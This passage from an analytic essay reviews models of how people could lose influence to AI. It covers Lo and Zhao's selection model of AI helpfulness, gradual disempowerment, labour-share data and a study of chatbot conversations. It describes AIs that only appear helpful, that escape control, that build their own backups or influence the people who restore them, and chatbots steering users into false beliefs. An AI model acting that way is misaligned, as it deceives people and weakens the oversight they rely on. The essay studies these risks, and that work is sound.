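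The insurance result relies on copies acting independently, so that some help while others don't. But copies of one model may well all behave alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao show that selection would then favour either always helping or never helping. With the example's numbers and perfect accuracy, it would favour always helping when *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> is below about 0.16, and never helping when it is above that.

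### How the insurance lapses

A lineage can spend resources on its own repair capacity instead of on people. Lo and Zhao compare the returns. A unit of resources spent on helping people brings *rh*<sub>H</sub>/*c* units of restoration after a failure, which is ten units with perfect accuracy, *c* = 0.10 and *h*<sub>H</sub> = 1. If better technology raises the return on self-repair to eleven units, selection switches entirely to self-repair. The lineage still spends resources on protection against failure, but helping people drops to zero at once instead of declining gradually.

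Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair, doubling the number of AIs halves the amount available to each copy. In the example, this would raise *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub> from 0.25 to 0.50 and cut the share of helpful behaviour from 0.26 to 0.03. The loss becomes permanent if AIs can keep multiplying without human repairs. Otherwise, failures keep reducing their numbers, and helpfulness can return. Population growth matters less when a repair serves every copy at once, as a software patch does. Lo and Zhao assume repairs of this kind elsewhere in the paper.

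The insurance also depends on people continuing to judge AIs carefully, which takes time and money. Everyone, including people who restore AIs at random, may benefit from the better-behaved AIs that result. Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two heritable types. If both types benefit equally, careful people always leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear, and so does the AIs' helpfulness. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, they can survive, but only if there are enough of them to affect which AIs spread.

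This is not very plausible as biology, because a human generation lasts 25 to 120 AI generations and people can change their habits much faster than their genes. But people are still tempted to leave the checking to others. Governments often deal with such problems by paying for inspections out of taxes, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the model leaves out such institutions.

### How much help is enough?

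Selection might favour some helpfulness but too little for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity increases human population growth, that self-directed activity reduces it, and that both effects get stronger as AIs come to outnumber people. The harm is an assumption of the model, though competition for land and energy would be one way for it to arise. If the effects can grow without limit, the share of helpful behaviour must exceed

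harm/(benefit + harm)

where each is measured per unit of activity. If helpful activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, the required share is one third. The 0.26 in the example would fall short. People would then die out if AIs could also multiply fast enough without human repairs.

If AIs can't repair themselves, people can't die out in the model, even when the AIs help too little. As the human population shrinks, so does its ability to restore AIs, so each failure cuts the number of AIs more deeply and people get a chance to recover. Butler was partly right, because the AIs' complete dependence on people protects people from extinction, even though it doesn't make the AIs kind.

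When AIs can repair themselves, the outcome may depend on luck. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao let human repair capacity grow with the human population. More people made helping more valuable to AIs, and more help allowed the population to grow. Meanwhile the AIs multiplied, which made their self-directed activity more harmful. People prospered in 52% of 1,000 runs, meaning that helpfulness passed the required share within ten human generations and the human population kept growing after that. All the runs started the same way and differed only in when failures happened. One successful run had five failures in the first human generation, while an unsuccessful run had only one. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of AI while people were still building up their repair capacity.

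The 52% is not a forecast, because nobody has estimated the model's parameters from data and there is no record of past failures to calculate *p* from. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, with no self-repair and no rewards in ordinary times. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward worth 20% of a copy's ordinary earnings raised this to 36%, and making four of the ranges more favourable at once, without the reward, raised it to 99.7%. The percentages mostly reflect the choice of ranges, but the effect of the reward suggests that people would do better to reward helpful AIs regularly than to rely on rescuing them after failures.

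### After people lose control

For now, people can not only reward AIs but also decide which ones to deploy and copy. They can use this control to breed helpful AIs, as Boudry and Friederich expect. But when evaluation is imperfect, harsh penalties can backfire by favouring AIs that only appear helpful or that escape control.

Helpfulness that people have bred or trained into AIs may not outlast human control. Suppose helping uses 5% of a lineage's resources, failures are rare, and people restore AIs at random and offer no other reward. Over 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to a rival that never does, would fall to about 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or 0.08, of its starting value.

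The decline is much slower if people keep targeting their repairs. In three simulated cases of this kind, the share of helpful behaviour still averaged at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended, although selection was pushing it towards 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. Approaching those levels typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or centuries at the present pace. AIs could therefore seem reliably helpful for decades while heading for a level too low to sustain people. Hendrycks expects AI generations to shrink eventually to minutes or less. At one minute each, 2,200 generations would take about a day and a half.

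The AIs in the model don't plan ahead. Each copy helps with an inherited probability, so the model shows how selection could remove a habit of cooperation but not when an AI would decide to stop cooperating. An AI that could plan might go on helping people because it expected to need them after the next failure. It might also build its own backups long before selection favoured lineages that did so, or try to influence the people who decide which AIs to restore.

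## What happens when economies and states no longer need people?

People could lose the protection that comes from being useful even if every AI did as it was told. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and governments serve people partly because they need them, and that AI could end this need. The paper calls the result gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover.

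Kulveit and colleagues describe an institution as aligned if it gives people what they want. People deliberately keep institutions aligned by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people. For example, a government that starves its population soon runs short of taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more to keep institutions aligned than deliberate control does, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

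If economies and states no longer depended on people, people's deliberate control over them would weaken too. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers have money to withhold. Even an election result needs officials, police and soldiers to carry it out. Today they are people, who can refuse an order to ignore the result.

### The coffee drinker's wage

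People in a rich city can reliably buy coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, shippers and baristas keep supplying it, mostly for their own gain. None of these workers has to care about the customers. Customers can pay because they also do work that somebody finds useful.

If AI did all this work more cheaply, coffee might cost less, but the customer would no longer have a wage to buy it with. The money would go to whoever owned the AI, and businesses would produce what those owners wanted. If they wanted computing power more than coffee, land and energy would shift from coffee to computing.

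Firms also need people as customers, but this gives no single firm much reason to keep its workers. Suppose that 1,000 firms each pay $1 million in wages, and that the workers spend it evenly across all the firms. A firm that replaces its staff with AI costing $400,000 saves $600,000 and loses only $1,000 in sales, because its workers spent nearly all their money elsewhere. Every other firm has the same incentive, and once they have all acted on it, workers buy $1 million less from each firm. Owners and AI companies may spend enough to replace those sales, but they will buy different things.

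Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay social contributions and follow rules on wages and safety, while few equivalent costs apply to AI. People who expect AI to take over a job also have less reason to train for it, so human skills could decline before AI is good enough to replace them.

The outcome could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than they are today, living on dividends or a basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the absolute case, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because firms stopped maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. (Comparative advantage might leave people some paid work, but not necessarily at a wage they could live on.)

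Rising incomes would not rule out either case. In the paper's simplified projection, wages grow early in automation and collapse before it is complete. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who hand work to AI may still be able to replace the AI or revise the arrangement. Their disempowerment becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to regain influence.

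### A state that lives on taxes from AI

Suppose a government spends $100 on a child's schooling, and the child grows up to pay an extra $150 in tax. Even a government that doesn't care about children then has a reason to build schools. If AI takes the job the child would have done, the extra tax disappears, and the government might raise more by spending the $100 on electricity for data centres.

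An elected government might still build schools because voters want them, but ignoring voters would be less risky. Citizens who pay little tax cannot do much damage by refusing to pay it, and an automated army has no soldiers who might side with protesters. AI surveillance might also let the government break up protests before they spread. In the simple model of reciprocity, the weaker party can punish the stronger one only by withdrawing its help. Citizens can also threaten revolt, which gives them some protection even when they have little to offer, but AI could remove that protection too.

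Oil-rich states provide a partial test of what happens when governments need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and rely less on taxing their citizens. Their rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and citizens tend to participate less in politics. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine drew a similar comparison in their 2025 essays on the "intelligence curse", a name that echoes the "resource curse" of countries rich in oil or minerals.

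Norway is the best-known exception, having remained a democracy after becoming a major oil exporter. But its parliamentary government dates from 1884 and women's suffrage from 1913, long before it struck oil in the North Sea in 1969. It also still taxes its people heavily and could not function without their work. Norway is therefore good evidence that established institutions can survive a large oil income, but much weaker evidence that they could survive if the state did not need its citizens at all.

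Qatar is a harder case for the theory. Migrants do most of the work there but have no vote, while citizens, a small minority, receive generous benefits and well-paid public jobs. If useful work were enough to protect people, the migrants should be better off than the citizens. One explanation is that individual migrants are easy to replace, so their work gives them little bargaining power. Another is that rulers look after people they regard as their own, useful or not. The citizens' position resembles relative disempowerment, since they are prosperous but have little say in government. But Qatar still needs people to do its work and staff its army, so it has not reached the condition that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

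### How the losses reinforce one another

Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem from the economy to the state. People would then depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Meanwhile, AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and make more money from the resulting laws and public attitudes.

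Culture might not correct this. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. AI systems that write, recommend and read could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues cite an early example in Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies could later imitate it with little prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

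### The same loss with obedient AIs

Hendrycks agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that being useful protects people, and that competition between firms and between countries can take this protection away. But Hendrycks's argument about reciprocity is about an AI that stops cooperating with people after becoming far more capable than any of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about employers and governments doing so, which could happen much sooner because AI only has to be better value than the people it replaces.

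In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no AI needs to be selfish in the everyday sense. But an AI that takes a worker's job can still count as selfish in Hendrycks's broader sense, so the two accounts may sometimes describe the same event. They differ more over what would help. The built-in conscience Hendrycks proposes might stop an AI from deceiving people, but it would not stop a company from replacing its staff with honest AIs. Hendrycks also wants institutions to restrain AI, but Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that those institutions would keep serving people.

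If AIs reliably followed their owners' instructions, the owners would keep their influence even if everyone else lost theirs, and power would become extremely concentrated. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if the owners also handed their decisions over to AIs. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise, and owners who insist on supervising it will fall behind. Their argument depends on very strong competition, because a company with few rivals or a government that feels secure could keep people in charge.

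### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume steady technical progress and a mostly passive public. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. People respond to what they believe is happening. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs might organize before it does. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society caused by people's expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before such AI exists.

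He gives several reasons to expect the future to branch:

- Workers have resisted new technology before, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811–12 to the screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023. AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. People whose living depends on AI may organize to defend it.
- Countries differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over its companies.
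- Early decisions can be hard to undo. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and choices about AI could have similarly lasting effects.
- Some people will become attached to AI companions, while others will resent systems that limit their freedom.

There is already some evidence of a reaction. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure helped swing the US midterm elections of November 2026.

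The best reply is that people have to resist before they lose their leverage. Screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs puts no pressure on the employer, and a revolt is much harder against automated police. Jedlička notes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that events might follow a gradual path for years before unrest breaks out. By then it could be too late. His critique makes a smooth, worldwide decline seem less likely, but it also makes the timing of any reaction crucial. Differences between countries may not protect people either, if countries that restrain AI become poorer and weaker than those that don't.

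### What the figures can tell so far

If AI were already making people less necessary to the economy, labour's share of income should be falling. Kulveit and colleagues say labour's share of US GDP has been around 60% for over a century. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The share for the full year is on track to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

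These two figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show a fall of ten percentage points. The 49.6% leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. A separate official series includes an estimate of those earnings, and it does show a decline. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

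Most of the fall in labour's share probably came before AI was in wide use. In January, Fortune (2026) put the average for this decade at 55.6%, which was already about three quarters of the way down from the 2000 level to the latest figure. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the long-standing causes. The economist Harry Holzer told Fortune (2026) that part of the shift came from workers' loss of political power. Housing also contributed. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* calculates that rental income, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, grew 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew 68%. This faster growth in rental income lowers labour's share without any worker losing out to a machine.

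Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent fall in labour's share of income. S&P Global (2026) names it as a leading contributor since the pandemic, partly because companies have invested heavily in data centres and the returns go mainly to shareholders. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, argues in Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate the AI boom. Reuters reported that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he saw signs of it among younger and less experienced ones. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls, if profits grow faster.

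In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods, adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own, or hand over personal decisions. The risk of false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%.

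About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average.

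This is only indirect evidence of gradual disempowerment, because the study measures whether people's beliefs and choices remain their own, not whether the economy or the state still needs them. People can let a chatbot write all their messages and still have a wage and a vote, or use AI with perfect judgement and still lose their jobs to it. Two of the study's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They suggest that teams of people and AIs may outcompete people working alone before AIs can do so by themselves, and that more of the economy's work will reflect the AIs' judgement if the people in those teams defer too readily.

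### Which remedies keep people's leverage?

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy for gradual disempowerment, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. One is to measure it, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, or the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Measuring disempowerment doesn't by itself give people power, but it could help them notice the problem while they still have some.

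A second approach is to limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue they generate. A rule that a person must approve certain decisions gives that person the power to refuse, whereas a tax that pays for a basic income protects living standards but gives recipients nothing to withhold. Once people are no longer needed in practice, the power to refuse lasts only as long as the law requires their approval, and the gains from evading that law grow as AI improves. Practical dependence on people can erode too, as Lo and Zhao found for AIs that learn to repair themselves. Owning shares in AI companies would give people income and votes, but wealth may not preserve power for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite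 its strong starting position.

The third is to strengthen human influence directly, with faster and more representative democratic processes, laws that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. These would help people use the power they have, but they preserve leverage only if the resulting decisions bind whoever controls the money and the armed forces. The last, which the paper calls system-wide alignment, is research into how a civilization of people and AIs could keep serving human interests. It offers no leverage yet, because nobody knows what such a civilization would look like.

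A country that adopts the stricter limits on its own may give up growth and military strength. The most powerful economies could then be those whose people have the least influence. Rules that keep people necessary will therefore be hard to maintain without international agreement, especially in armed forces, where each side fears that the other will automate first.
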